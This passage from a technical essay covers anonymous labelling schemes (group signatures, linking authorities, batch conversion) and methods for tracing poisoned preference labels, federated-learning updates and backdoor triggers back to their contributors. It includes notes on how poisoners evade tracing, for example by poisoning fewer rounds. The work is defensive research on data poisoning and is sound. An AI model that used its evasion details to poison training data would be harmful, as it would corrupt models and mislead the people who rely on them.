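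Libert and Yung's *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model* defines the algorithms. "Reveal" takes the manager's secret key, a member's number in the register and the record of that member's enrolment, and returns the trapdoor. "Trace" takes a signature and the trapdoor and returns 1 or 0. The manager therefore has to know whom to trace before tracing can begin. A trainer with one poisoned label would send it to the manager, who would open its signature to find the saboteur's name, then give the trainer the trapdoor but not the name. The trainer would then run "Trace" 199,999 times to find the saboteur's other 199 labels.

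The trapdoor works on every signature the suspect makes with that credential, past or future. Kiayias and colleagues note that publishing a trapdoor can therefore double as a form of revocation. But if the manager releases Ruth's trapdoor because of a label that turns out to be an honest mistake, nobody can take it back, and she would need a new credential to be anonymous again.

Traceable signatures also let Ruth prove that a label is hers without keeping the random number $t$ from that signature, and her other signatures stay anonymous. Libert and Yung designed these proofs so that a dishonest member cannot copy one and pass off the label as their own. Their scheme also avoids treating a hash as a perfectly random function. Its signatures are almost 2.6 kilobytes each, or about 520 megabytes for the running example, compared with 86 megabytes for the simpler scheme.

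In principle, a linker could hold trapdoors for all 1,000 members and test each signature against every one of them. Slamanig and colleagues consider this inefficient because the work grows with the group and the manager has to send a new trapdoor whenever someone joins. They describe a faster variant by Chow, in which each signature carries a tag and the linker can use a member's trapdoor to compute all of that member's tags in advance, so tracing becomes a table lookup. However, each member can make only a fixed number of unlinkable signatures. Slamanig and colleagues consider this a drawback, but a limit of 200 would not restrict a labeller with a quota of 200 comparisons.

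### A pseudonym for each context

Direct anonymous attestation, which security chips use, has neither an opener nor a linker. Diaz and Lehmann, in *Group Signatures with User-Controlled and Sequential Linkability* (2021), use the same kind of pseudonym. Every signature names a scope, which can be any piece of text, and contains a pseudonym calculated from the scope and the member's secret:

$$\mathrm{nym} = H(\mathrm{scope})^{u}$$

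Here $H$ is a hash function whose outputs are elements of the group. The signature proves that the pseudonym and the certificate use the same $u$. If Ruth signs twice with the same scope, both signatures contain the same pseudonym, and anyone can see that the same person made both. With different scopes, the pseudonyms look unrelated.

For example, in the small group from the last section, all multiplication is modulo 23 and Ruth's secret is 5. If the scope "Tuesday" hashes to 3, her pseudonym on Tuesday is $3^5 = 13$. If "Wednesday" hashes to 6, her pseudonym on Wednesday is $6^5 = 2$. Nobody issues these pseudonyms to her or keeps a list of them.

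The drawback is that someone has to choose the scope before Ruth signs, and nobody can change it afterwards. Suppose the trainer prescribes one scope per day, and a saboteur makes 40 comparisons a day for five days, 20 of them poisoned each day. When the trainer finds one poisoned label from Tuesday, they can use its pseudonym to find the other 39 labels from that day, including 19 poisoned ones, but not the 80 poisoned labels from the other four days. A scope that covers the whole project would link them all, but it would also give every honest labeller a single pseudonym for the project, much like "labeller 417". Garms and Lehmann expect data collectors to avoid unlinkable signatures because they can't know in advance which links they will need.

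Narrow scopes do at least stop Ruth from filling several places when a trainer wants ten people's opinions on one comparison. If the scope is that comparison, her second signature repeats the pseudonym from her first and the trainer rejects it, while her labels on different comparisons stay unlinkable. The same technique exists for newer cryptography. *PLATRS* (2026), a lattice-based ring signature scheme for blockchains, calculates a tag from the signer's secret and an event, so two signatures by the same user on the same event can be linked.

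### Links that the signer proves later

Diaz and Lehmann also let the signer link signatures after the fact. Ruth can sign each label with a random scope, so that nothing links, and later prove that she made a particular set of them. The software does not have to handle the pseudonyms one at a time, because it can multiply them together:

$$\prod_i \mathrm{nym}_i = \Big(\prod_i H(\mathrm{scope}_i)\Big)^{u}$$

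One proof about the two products then covers the whole set. In the prototype, linking about 100 signatures took around 40 milliseconds. An earlier scheme took about 300 milliseconds to link two and also relied on a trusted opener.

Only Ruth can make the link, and the proof does not reveal her name. An honest labeller could use such a proof to show a new client that a hundred good labels came from one person, or to answer a charge of carelessness by presenting the rest of her week's work.

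A saboteur will decline to provide a proof linking their labels. The trainer could keep only labels that appear in somebody's weekly proof, but that would link all the labels each person made that week, as a weekly pseudonym would. A saboteur might also leave the poisoned labels out of the proof to keep a clean record. Diaz and Lehmann extend their scheme to rule out omissions, using chains of hashes that fix the order in which a member made the signatures. This guarantee covers only people who were honest when they signed and turned dishonest later, and a determined saboteur would tamper with the signing software from the start.

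### Blind conversion of a chosen batch

Garms and Lehmann wanted links that a data collector can ask for later, on selected data, from a helper who learns nothing. They call the helper the converter. In their 2019 scheme, every signature comes with a fresh pseudonym, which is an encryption of $h^y$ under the converter's key. Here $h$ is a public element and $y$ is the member's secret, the counterpart of $u$ above. The converter has a secret $k$ and publishes $K = g^k$. The trainer has a secret $b$ and publishes $B = g^b$. The other exponents, $a$, $s$, $w$ and $r$, are random. A conversion proceeds as follows:

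1. When Ruth signs, her software computes the pseudonym $(g^a,\ K^a h^y)$.
2. To ask for links, the trainer adds a second layer of encryption under its own key, which gives $g^{a+s}$, $g^w$ and $K^{a+s} B^w h^y$. The trainer encrypts the signed message under the same key.
3. The converter removes the layer under $K$, which leaves $B^w h^y$. The converter still can't read $h^y$, because the trainer's layer is in place.
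4. The converter picks one random number $r$ for the whole batch and raises everything to that power, which gives $g^{wr}$ and $B^{wr} h^{yr}$.
5. The converter adds fresh randomness to every ciphertext, shuffles the batch and returns it.
6. The trainer removes its own layer and obtains $h^{yr}$ next to each message.

All of Ruth's labels in the batch now carry the same value, $h^{yr}$, and other contributors' labels carry different values. In the small group, let $h = 4$, and let Ruth's secret $y$ be 5 and Samuel's be 7. Their values of $h^y$ are 12 and 8. If the converter picks $r = 3$, Ruth's labels are marked 3 and Samuel's are marked 6. In the next batch, with $r = 6$, the marks are 9 and 13. In a group of realistic size, nobody can feasibly tell that the 3 in one batch and the 9 in the other belong to the same person.

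Suppose the trainer has correctly identified all 1,000 poisoned labels and submits them as one batch. The converter returns them in ten bundles of 100. This takes seven exponentiations per label, or 7,000 in total, which should take a few seconds. In practice, the trainer's suspicions will be less accurate. If it submits every wrong label, including honest mistakes, the batch contains 10,950 labels and comes back in about 1,000 bundles. Ten of them hold around 105 labels each and the rest hold around ten, so the saboteurs' bundles still stand out.

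#### Why links from separate batches must not combine

If the converter used the same $r$ every time, $h^{yr}$ would be a permanent pseudonym. The trainer could then submit small batches, each for a good reason, and assemble everyone's complete history. Using a fresh $r$ for each batch is not enough to prevent this. Suppose one batch contains Ruth's labels from Monday and Tuesday, and another contains her labels from Tuesday and Wednesday. If the trainer can recognise a Tuesday label in both results, it can use that label to link Monday's to Wednesday's. The converter therefore re-encrypts and shuffles everything, so that the trainer can't match what comes back with what it sent. Garms and Lehmann call this property non-transitivity. It allows a converter to accept only 1,000 labels at a time and be sure that the trainer can't join the batches.

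This property is weaker for signed labels, though. Garms and Lehmann point out that if messages are unique, the data collector can match inputs to outputs anyway. Every record in the running example is unique because it contains a serial number and a hash of the prompt. The trainer could leave those out and submit only "wrong answer, medical question", but it would then learn that ten people account for the damage without learning which labels to remove. To remove the labels, the trainer has to recognise them, and then any label it submits in two batches links those batches. Batches with no label in common stay unlinked, but the converter can't prevent the trainer from reusing labels because it can't see what it is converting.

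The 2019 scheme also assumes that the trainer submits only genuine pseudonyms with their matching messages. A dishonest trainer could attach a marker to one of Ruth's pseudonyms and include it in every batch. *Selectively linkable group signatures* (Fraser, Garms and Lehmann, 2021) allows for dishonest requests and makes the results publicly verifiable, so an outsider can check that a converted label still carries a valid signature. The 2019 scheme returns only a list of pseudonyms.

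A dishonest converter can link everything but can't name anyone. During enrolment, the issuer sees the secret $y$ only in the form $h_1^y$, and nobody knows a feasible way to match $h_1^y$ with $h^y$. Even if the vendor, trainer and converter pool everything they have, they cannot tell from the signatures which enrolled person made a bundle.

This protection makes the signatures larger, because the security proof requires each one to also contain an encryption of $y$ under a public key from the setup. Anyone with the matching secret key could recover $y$ from each signature and so link everything a labeller signs. The vendor, who issued the certificates, could also use the secret key to match each $y$ to an enrolled person and sign in that person's place. Whoever runs the setup therefore has to ensure that no one has the secret key. With keys sized for 128-bit security, each signature takes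 up about 5 kilobytes, and all the dataset's signatures together take up about a gigabyte.

### Starting from one bad label

An investigation may well begin with a single poisoned label rather than a list of 1,000. The table compares what the trainer has to do to find the saboteur's other 199 labels and how the search affects the 999 other labellers.

| Design | Work needed | Labels found | Effect on the other labellers |
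|---|---|---|---|
| Linking authority | 199,999 comparisons by the linker | 199 | The trainer learns only that their labels do not match |
| Traceable signatures | One opening, then 199,999 tests | 199 | None |
| One pseudonym per day | A search for the pseudonym | 39 | Everyone's labels are linked within each day from the start |
| Proof by the signer | The saboteur's cooperation | Probably none | None |
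| Batch conversion | 1.4 million exponentiations by the converter | 199 | The trainer gets everyone's labels in bundles |

Batch conversion gives honest labellers the least protection here, although it reveals the least to the party that does the linking. To find every match for one label, the trainer has to put all the candidates into the batch, and the result also links the candidates to each other. If the saboteur kept to the subject where the model misbehaves, the trainer can limit the damage by submitting only labels on that subject. Linking authorities and traceable signatures can single out one contributor, but someone has to hold a key that could expose any contributor.

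Only the pseudonym per context requires a decision before the labels exist. The other designs let the trainer wait until it finds misuse, although a proof by the signer requires the suspect to cooperate. In batch conversion, waiting can mean repeated work because each batch uses a fresh $r$. A trainer that links some bad labels in March and finds more in June has to convert the March labels again to compare them with the new ones. For federated learning, where faults build up over many rounds, Mishra and colleagues chose a different kind of handle, so that a new fault can be added directly to a client's existing record.

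### Worker numbers and a sealed table of names

A vendor could avoid this cryptography by giving every worker a permanent number, delivering the labels marked with those numbers, and sealing the table that matches numbers to names. The trainer could then link each worker's labels with a single database query, before or after finding misuse, without ever seeing a name.

In this simple form, the trainer has every labeller's complete history from the first day. Lehmann lists this as a weakness of static pseudonyms because it allows inference attacks, in which someone combines many harmless records to identify a person. The vendor can easily fix this by putting a fresh random number on each label, keeping the table of who made which label to itself, and answering the trainer's questions about which labels share an author. The vendor then acts as a linking authority, using a database instead of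 a key.

Compared with this improved version, the cryptography adds two things. One is evidence of who made a label. A vendor can edit its own table to shield a favoured worker or blame someone who has left, and the trainer would not be able to tell. With group signatures, the vendor cannot produce a label that links to Ruth's unless she signed it. Ordinary signatures could provide much of the same evidence, though. Ruth could sign each label with her own key, and the vendor could pass on only the label, keeping the signature on file in case of a dispute.

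The other addition is harder to imitate, because with a sealed table, one party can connect every label to a name, and so can anyone who steals the table or obtains it by court order. Lehmann describes the same problem in European plans for communication between cars. Each car would receive 100 short-term certificates a week and switch certificates every five minutes, so that nobody could follow it by its messages. The authority that issues the certificates would be a bottleneck for both security and privacy, and expensive to run. With group signatures, a car could make its own pseudonyms. In Garms and Lehmann's scheme, no table from labels to names exists, and the parties could not reconstruct one from the signatures.

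This benefit disappears if the vendor watches the work. When Ruth logs in to the vendor's website under her own name to compare responses, the vendor can record each choice. Time-tracking software like Mercor's makes this even easier. A group signature would hide her choices from the vendor only if her labels reached the trainer without going through her account and the vendor paid her without knowing which labels it was paying for. The cryptography also doesn't protect against a vendor that enrols the same person twice, because signatures from that person's two credentials never link.

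For an ordinary labelling contract, a table with fresh numbers and signatures on file gives the trainer nearly everything that linkable group signatures would, and it costs much less. There is a stronger case for group signatures when contributors can send their work directly to the trainer and no party needs to see both the names and the contributions. Federated learning can come closer to this than a labelling platform, because clients train on their own devices.

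## Finding the harmful contribution after training

The trainer must find one bad label before searching for a saboteur's other labels. Signatures do not help find the first one, because poisoned and honest labels both carry valid signatures. To trace a model's misbehaviour to a particular record, the trainer has to estimate how much each training item contributed.

### From one failure to a list of suspects

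An investigation usually begins when somebody reports a bad response. The trainer then works backwards:

1. It reproduces the failure and writes it down as an example $\hat z$, which consists of the prompt and the bad response.
2. It gives every training item $z$ an influence score, an estimate of how much that item pushed the model towards $\hat z$.
3. It sorts the items by score and picks a cutoff.
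4. People read the items above the cutoff and decide which are actually wrong.

The most direct way to measure an item's influence is to retrain the model without it and see whether the failure goes away. For the running example, that would take 200,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients instead.

The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits an example $z$. Its gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$ is the direction in which a change of parameters increases the loss fastest. A training step on $z$ moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, by $-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this step changes the loss on the failure by

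$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta;\hat z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta;z).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowered the loss on $\hat z$ and so made the bad response more likely.

The parameters change throughout training, so an item may matter a lot early on and hardly at all later. The trainer therefore saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and adds up the similarities. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, use this version:

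$$I(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\big)$$

The sum runs over the checkpoints $t$. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposed. An earlier method, TracInCP, multiplies the gradients without dividing by their lengths, which favours items with long gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and the failure's gradient is $(3,4)$. An item with gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ points in exactly the same direction, but the plain product is only 5. An item with gradient $(10,0)$ gets 30, although its cosine is 0.6. This matters for language models because short responses tend to have longer gradients, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*

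### How a preference label reaches the deployed model

A preference label affects the deployed model only through the reward model used in reinforcement learning. A chatbot may therefore tell a user to take a double dose of a medicine even though no labeller ever saw that answer.

To narrow down the cause of a bad response, the trainer can check whether the reward model scores it above a safe response to the same prompt. If it does, the trainer can look for the preference labels that caused this. Otherwise, the labels are a less likely cause, and the fault may have come from earlier training or from reinforcement learning itself. Direct preference optimisation has no reward model, so the trainer can score each comparison against the language model directly.

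Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two possible choices on a comparison push the reward model's parameters in opposite directions, so reversing a label reverses the sign of its cosine score. The formula doesn't account for the labeller's reasons, so if Ruth misreads a comparison and a saboteur deliberately mislabels it, their labels have the same influence score.

The top of the ranking will therefore contain honest mistakes as well as poison. In the whole dataset, only about one in eleven wrong labels is poisoned. The proportion is higher among labels on the subject of the failure if the poison is concentrated there. For example, if labellers can choose their tasks, all 1,000 poisoned labels might be among 10,000 comparisons about medicine. The other 9,000 would contain about 450 honest mistakes, so more than two in three wrong labels about medicine would be poisoned.

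Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this kind of tracing on reward models. They used an older score, the influence function, which estimates how the loss on a set of test comparisons would change if one training label had slightly more weight:

$$-\nabla L_{\mathrm{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for how the other data constrain the parameters. The test comparisons here show good behaviour, so a positive score means that the label was harmful. Min and colleagues trained only 42 million parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, but $H$ would still have had nearly two thousand trillion entries, so they approximated its inverse. They also compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For the 200,000 labels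 in the running example, this compression would reduce storage from 32 terabytes to about 51 gigabytes.

One experiment reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses, and another reversed 4.17% to favour flattery. Influence scores were better at finding the reversed labels than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods. In the original data, which had no deliberately reversed labels, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong, so a trainer who treated every flagged label as bad would have been mistaken about half the time.

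The method needs test comparisons that isolate the fault. To find the preference for length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was also concise. For flattery, 171 examples were enough. A trainer who knows only that the model got worse can't build such a set.

Tracing behaviour through the reinforcement learning stage is less reliable. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model and tried to find the training responses that had taught it. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without referring to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. A score can therefore look informative merely because some steps changed the model more than others. A trainer investigating labels should test the reward model directly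 where possible.

### Scoring clients in federated learning

Clients in federated learning send updates, which already show how they want to change the parameters. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, built a method called FLForensics on this. It starts from an input $x$ that the finished model wrongly classifies as $y$, the label the attacker wanted. Client $i$ gets the score

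$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^{(i)},$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update. The sum covers the rounds that the server saved and in which the client took part. A high score means that the client's updates, taken together, pushed the model towards the mistake.

This score alone would incriminate some honest clients. Suppose an attacker has taught the model to classify any picture with a certain sticker as a cat. An honest client with many genuine cat pictures also pushes the model towards "cat", including for a picture with the sticker. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way but with an input unrelated to the attack, which can be random noise.

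| Client | $s_i$ (attacked input) | $s'_i$ (unrelated input) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | High | Low |
| Honest, with many examples of the target label | High | High |
| Honest, with few such examples | Low | Low |

A clustering algorithm then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. Clusters with a positive average $s_i$ are candidates. FLForensics flags the candidates whose ratio of $s'_i$ to $s_i$ is no higher than the ratio for all candidates combined.

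Because the cutoff is relative, at least one candidate cluster always meets it, so the method could flag someone even if the failure was an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues propose a preliminary check. If both scores are similar in every candidate cluster, the input was probably not part of an attack. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

FLForensics was tested on four image datasets and one of tweets, with three attacks on each. Most tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the smallest had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 tests. In the other four, it missed at most two attackers and wrongly flagged at most three honest clients. Without the second score, it typically flagged about ten of 80 honest clients. In one test where it missed two attackers, retraining without the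 flagged clients reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

Attackers can evade FLForensics by poisoning less often, but this makes their attack less effective. When each attacker had only a 20% chance of poisoning a given round, FLForensics missed seven of the 20 attackers, and the attack worked on 20% of its targets instead of 68%. The method does not work against attacks that just make the model worse in general, because these have no particular target to trace.

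The server also has to store the updates. For a small image classifier, 150 saved rounds from 100 clients took up 15 gigabytes. The same number of full updates to a language model with 8 billion parameters would take up about 240 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the server would have to compress them or train only a small part of the model.

### Scoring owners by their most suspicious items

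Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations that train a model together on data they will not show each other. Several servers train the model through secure multi-party computation, which lets them compute on data that none of them can read. After a failure, UTrace computes the cosine score $I(z,\hat z)$ for each item and then a single score for each data owner.

The obvious owner score is an average over all the owner's items. But if an owner has 5,000 images and has poisoned five, the other 4,995 determine the average. UTrace averages only the $k$ highest scores:

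$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\text{the } j\text{-th highest score among owner } i\text{'s items})$$

In tests on images, $k = 32$ worked well for several attacks. With $k$ below 16, the selection could miss the poison, and a very large $k$ brought the dilution back.

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets of images, text and malware. In most tests, ten owners supplied the data and one to four of them were malicious. To decide whom to accuse, they set a cutoff score for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, based on the scores owners get when a clean model makes ordinary mistakes. The table shows the share of malicious owners above this cutoff for four attacks on one image dataset.

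| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a visible trigger and false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation: false labels on one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew: slightly altered images with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent: altered images that plant a hidden trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The attackers divided the poison among themselves, so each of four attackers had less of it. In the Witches' Brew tests, a malicious owner still always ranked first by score, even when no score exceeded the cutoff. With 20 owners, eight of them malicious, UTrace still found at least 60% of the attackers in the subpopulation attack.

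UTrace's forerunners instead used approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Poison Forensics, from 2022, clusters training examples, unlearns each cluster and clears it if the failure persists. Camel unlearns one owner's data at a time and checks whether the model recovers. But if two owners supply the same poison, removing either one's data leaves enough for the failure to continue, so the test clears both. Rose and colleagues found that an unlearning score caught 92% of attackers in the subpopulation attack when there was one malicious owner, but 1.6% when there were four. Against Sleeper Agent, the unlearning score did better than UTrace, catching 79% of single attackers. Gradient scores are the safer choice for the running example, which has ten saboteurs, because an item's score at a given checkpoint does not depend on how many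 copies of it exist.

### Scoring single items before linking them

FLForensics and UTrace both require contributions to be grouped by contributor from the start. FLForensics adds up a client's updates over many rounds, and UTrace selects the highest scores within each owner's data. With unlinkable signatures, the trainer cannot group its 200,000 labels this way. It could ask the linker to group them all first, but then it would have every honest labeller's full record before it suspected anyone.

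The trainer can instead score each label individually first, flag the highest scores, and have only the flagged labels linked. Contributors with unusually many flagged labels become suspects. The trainer then asks for the rest of their labels and scores all of each suspect's labels together. This second round should use different examples of the failure, because the same coincidences would otherwise make a contributor who came under suspicion by chance look guilty again.

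How well this works depends on how the poison is spread. Suppose each labeller submits 200 labels, the scores of sincere labels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned labels score higher on average by a fixed amount, called the shift. The trainer flags every label that scores above 2.33. Since 1% of sincere labels do, an honest labeller has two flagged labels on average. The table compares this with averaging each labeller's 200 scores, which would require linking all the labels from each labeller.

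| What each saboteur does | Flagged labels per saboteur | Honest labellers with about as many | Saboteur's average, in standard deviations above honest labellers' | Honest labellers with as high an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons 100 labels, shift of 2 | 38 | None | 14 | None |
| Poisons 100 labels, shift of 0.5 | 4.4 | About 140 | 3.5 | Fewer than one |
| Poisons 10 labels, shift of 3 | 9.4 | Fewer than one | 2.1 | About 17 |

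The trainer loses most in the second case, where many labels each do a little harm. Few of these labels score high enough to be flagged, and the evidence becomes strong only when the trainer adds up all 200. The trainer could still investigate everyone with four or more flagged labels. Their complete bundles would expose about six of the ten saboteurs, but the trainer would also link the full records of about 140 honest labellers.

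When saboteurs poison only a few labels but each has a strong effect, scoring single labels works better than a plain average, which dilutes the effect. UTrace addresses this dilution by selecting the highest scores, and a cutoff for single labels has a similar effect. If the poison is both rare and weak, say ten labels with a shift of 1, neither method finds it, because a saboteur would have three flagged labels and an average within the normal range.

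In federated learning, the loss can be larger. If a client's updates varied independently from round to round, adding them up over 150 rounds would increase the ratio of a steady push to the noise about twelvefold, because the push grows with the number of rounds and the noise only with the square root of that number. A real client trains on the same data every round, so its updates are not independent and the gain is smaller. Adding up a client's updates also requires the server to see each one, which secure aggregation prevents.

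### How well single items can be traced in language models

If items are scored first, the result depends on the quality of each item's score. For language models, the older gradient methods often score items poorly. Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 harmless ones, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture, and tried to trace the models' harmful responses back to the training data. Only 10% to 23% of the 250 items that influence functions ranked highest were harmful, compared with 5% for a random selection.

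The paper's own method, RepT, uses a model's internal activity instead of its parameters. For each example, it records the state of one layer at the end of the prompt and the direction that state would have to move to produce the first piece of the response. It then compares the failure's record with each training item's. Of the 250 top-ranked items, 97% to 99% were harmful, as were 98.5% of the top 100 for a model with 70 billion parameters. In a test where a short trigger, "TY", changed the sentiment of the response, RepT also found nearly all the poisoned examples, while none of the older methods got above 8% in the top 250.

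These tests are easier than an investigation of preference labels, because the harmful examples differed plainly from the rest and the failures closely resembled the poison that caused them. Under such conditions, ranking training items by their resemblance to the failure works well even if it measures causes poorly. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that scoring against a single failure can favour training items with similar wording over those with similar meaning. They instead score items against a concept inside the model, such as a direction in its activity that corresponds to a kind of behaviour. For a trainer with several reports of the same fault, this would make the results depend less on how one user phrased a question.

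Trainers who have not saved any gradients can still search the text of their training data for the source. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out that large code completion systems typically don't keep gradients. Their method, CodeTracer, has a language model describe what is unsafe about a bad completion, retrieves the 500 most similar training files, and asks the language model whether each contains the same unsafe logic. The researchers usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks, and an investigation took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. In one test, it also flagged 40 clean files, which were only 0.05% of the clean files but two out of three of the files it flagged.

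There is less text to inspect in a preference label. The labeller typically only chooses between two responses written by a model, so only the choice can be malicious. A language model could still search for comparisons in which the labeller preferred a response with the same fault. Like influence scores, this search would find honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to identify its own sources. Each training example appears both in its normal form and with a special marker at the start and a tag for its source dataset at the end. When a developer later adds the marker to a prompt, the model produces the tag along with its response. With five datasets, the tag was right about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%, so the trainer may not need to build tags into the model.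 The method also worked well with tags for 199 individual authors, but whether it would work for millions of sources is unknown.

A tag for each labeller would require the trainer to know before training which labels share an author, and that would give up unlinkability for everyone. Tags for projects or weekly deliveries would avoid this. If a tag narrowed the search to one delivery out of fifty, the trainer would have 4,000 labels to score instead of 200,000.

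Different attribution methods can also point to different suspects. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A trainer that wants to penalise contributors should therefore choose its method and cutoff before looking at any results, and preferably penalise only those whom a second method also identifies.

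### What the pipeline has to keep

An influence score identifies a training item, but the trainer must still trace that item to a signature. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that keeps this connection. CalTrain trains on encrypted data inside protected hardware. For each item, it stores the label, the source, a hash of the original and a fingerprint taken from the network's second-to-last layer. After a failure, investigators search for training items with the same label and similar fingerprints. They then ask the sources for the originals and use the hashes to check that the model was trained on them.

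In a test with a face recognition model, this search found poisoned pictures that made the model identify other people as a particular actor. It also found three pictures of women labelled with the actor's name. Gu and colleagues checked the actor's 1,000 pictures by hand and found that at least 24% were clearly mislabelled, though possibly without harmful intent.

In an anonymous system, a group signature would replace the source field, so investigators would not know whom to ask for the original. They could publish the hash and invite the signer to come forward, but a saboteur would be unlikely to do so. The trainer therefore has to keep the originals itself. This is easy for preference labels, but keeping clients' private data would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so there the trainer can keep at most the signed updates.

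The signed records also have to remain verifiable after preprocessing. If a cleaning script removes a space from a response, the signed hash no longer matches. The pipeline should leave the signed records unchanged and give each processed item a pointer to its signed record.

Deduplication can also break the connection. If several labellers judge the same comparison and the pipeline keeps one copy, it must keep all their signatures with that copy. Otherwise, the labeller whose record survived would take the blame for everyone who gave the same answer.

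Filters remove labels that look wrong, and majority votes exclude labels that lose. These labels never influence the model, but they are still evidence about the people who signed them. Suppose three people judge each comparison, one of them is a saboteur, and the two honest labellers each make mistakes 5% of the time. The saboteur's wrong answer wins only when at least one honest labeller also gets it wrong, which happens about 10% of the time. A pipeline that stores only the winning label with its signatures would therefore discard about nine-tenths of the evidence against the saboteur. The pipeline should store every vote with its signature and record which votes agreed with the result, so that an honest labeller who was outvoted isn't blamed for a decision they opposed.

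Signatures take up far less space than even the compressed gradients. The trainer can recompute gradients later if it has kept the data, the checkpoints and the learning rates, but it can't recreate a signature it has thrown away.

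## Judging careless labellers when their labels are unlinked

Carelessness usually causes no particular failure, because random errors only weaken the reward model's preferences, so the trainer has no bad response from which to calculate influence scores. A careless label also looks like a careful person's occasional mistake. Careless labellers differ from careful ones only in how often they are wrong, and nobody can calculate a person's error rate without knowing which labels came from that person.

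### How much a wrong label reveals about its author

Leave the saboteurs aside, and suppose that 50 of the 1,000 labellers are careless and get 40% of their comparisons wrong, while the other 950 get 10% wrong. The trainer finds one wrong label. The probability that its author is careless is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.02}{0.115} \approx 17\%.$$

This is more than three times the 5% for a labeller picked at random, but a trainer who acted on it would accuse a careful person about five times out of six.

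Now suppose the trainer has 20 labels that it knows come from one person, on questions with known answers, and eight are wrong. The odds that this person is careless start at 5 to 95. Each wrong answer multiplies them by $0.4/0.1 = 4$, and each right answer by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$:

$$\frac{5}{95} \times 4^{8} \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{12} \approx 26.6$$

Odds of 26.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 96%. This case is typical, because a careless labeller makes eight errors in 20 on average. The table shows what happens if the trainer rejects everyone who makes at least a certain number of errors.

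| Errors in 20 that lead to rejection | Careless labellers rejected, of 50 | Careful labellers rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 44 | 11 |
| 7 or more | 37 | 2 |
| 8 or more | 29 | Fewer than one |

Shorter series are much less informative. Four errors in ten give 54%, and two in five give 20%.

If the answers are unlinked, the trainer can only count them. The 1,000 labellers give 20,000 answers to the questions with known answers, and about 2,300 of these are wrong, an error rate of 11.5%. The trainer would see the same result if nobody was careless and all 1,000 labellers made mistakes at this rate. Collecting more unlinked answers would not help the trainer tell the two situations apart.

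The benefit of finding careless labellers is modest, though. Removing all 50 would lower the error rate in the remaining labels from 11.5% to 10%. The trainer would also stop paying for bad work, but this is a weak reason to link all the work of 950 careful people.

### Test questions with known answers

The usual way to get such a series is to hide test questions among the ordinary ones, without telling the labeller which are tests. The trainer counts the correct answers to the tests and uses the result to estimate the quality of the labeller's other work. The 2020 paper on Dragoon describes this as the only quality-based payment rule built into Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The makers of the image collection ImageNet also used it.

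The trainer therefore has to know which test answers came from the same person, and then which ordinary labels that person made. With a linking authority, it could do this in two steps. It would first ask for links among the 20,000 test answers only, and find about 30 people with eight or more errors. The authority would then find the ordinary labels of those 30. The trainer would also see everyone else's test answers grouped by person, 20 to a group, but their ordinary labels would stay unlinked.

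Alternatively, each labeller can submit many answers at once. In Dragoon, a labeller answers 106 yes-or-no questions in one batch, including the test questions. Dragoon does not make labellers anonymous, but an anonymous labeller could sign a whole batch with one group signature. The trainer would learn that one person made all 106 labels, but nothing about that person's other batches.

Lu and colleagues have labellers encrypt their answers so that others can't copy them. To reject someone's work, a trainer has to decrypt the failed test answers and prove that the decryption is correct. The proof takes about 10 milliseconds and 50 megabytes of memory, compared with two minutes and 10 gigabytes for a general-purpose proof.

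### Estimating error rates without known answers

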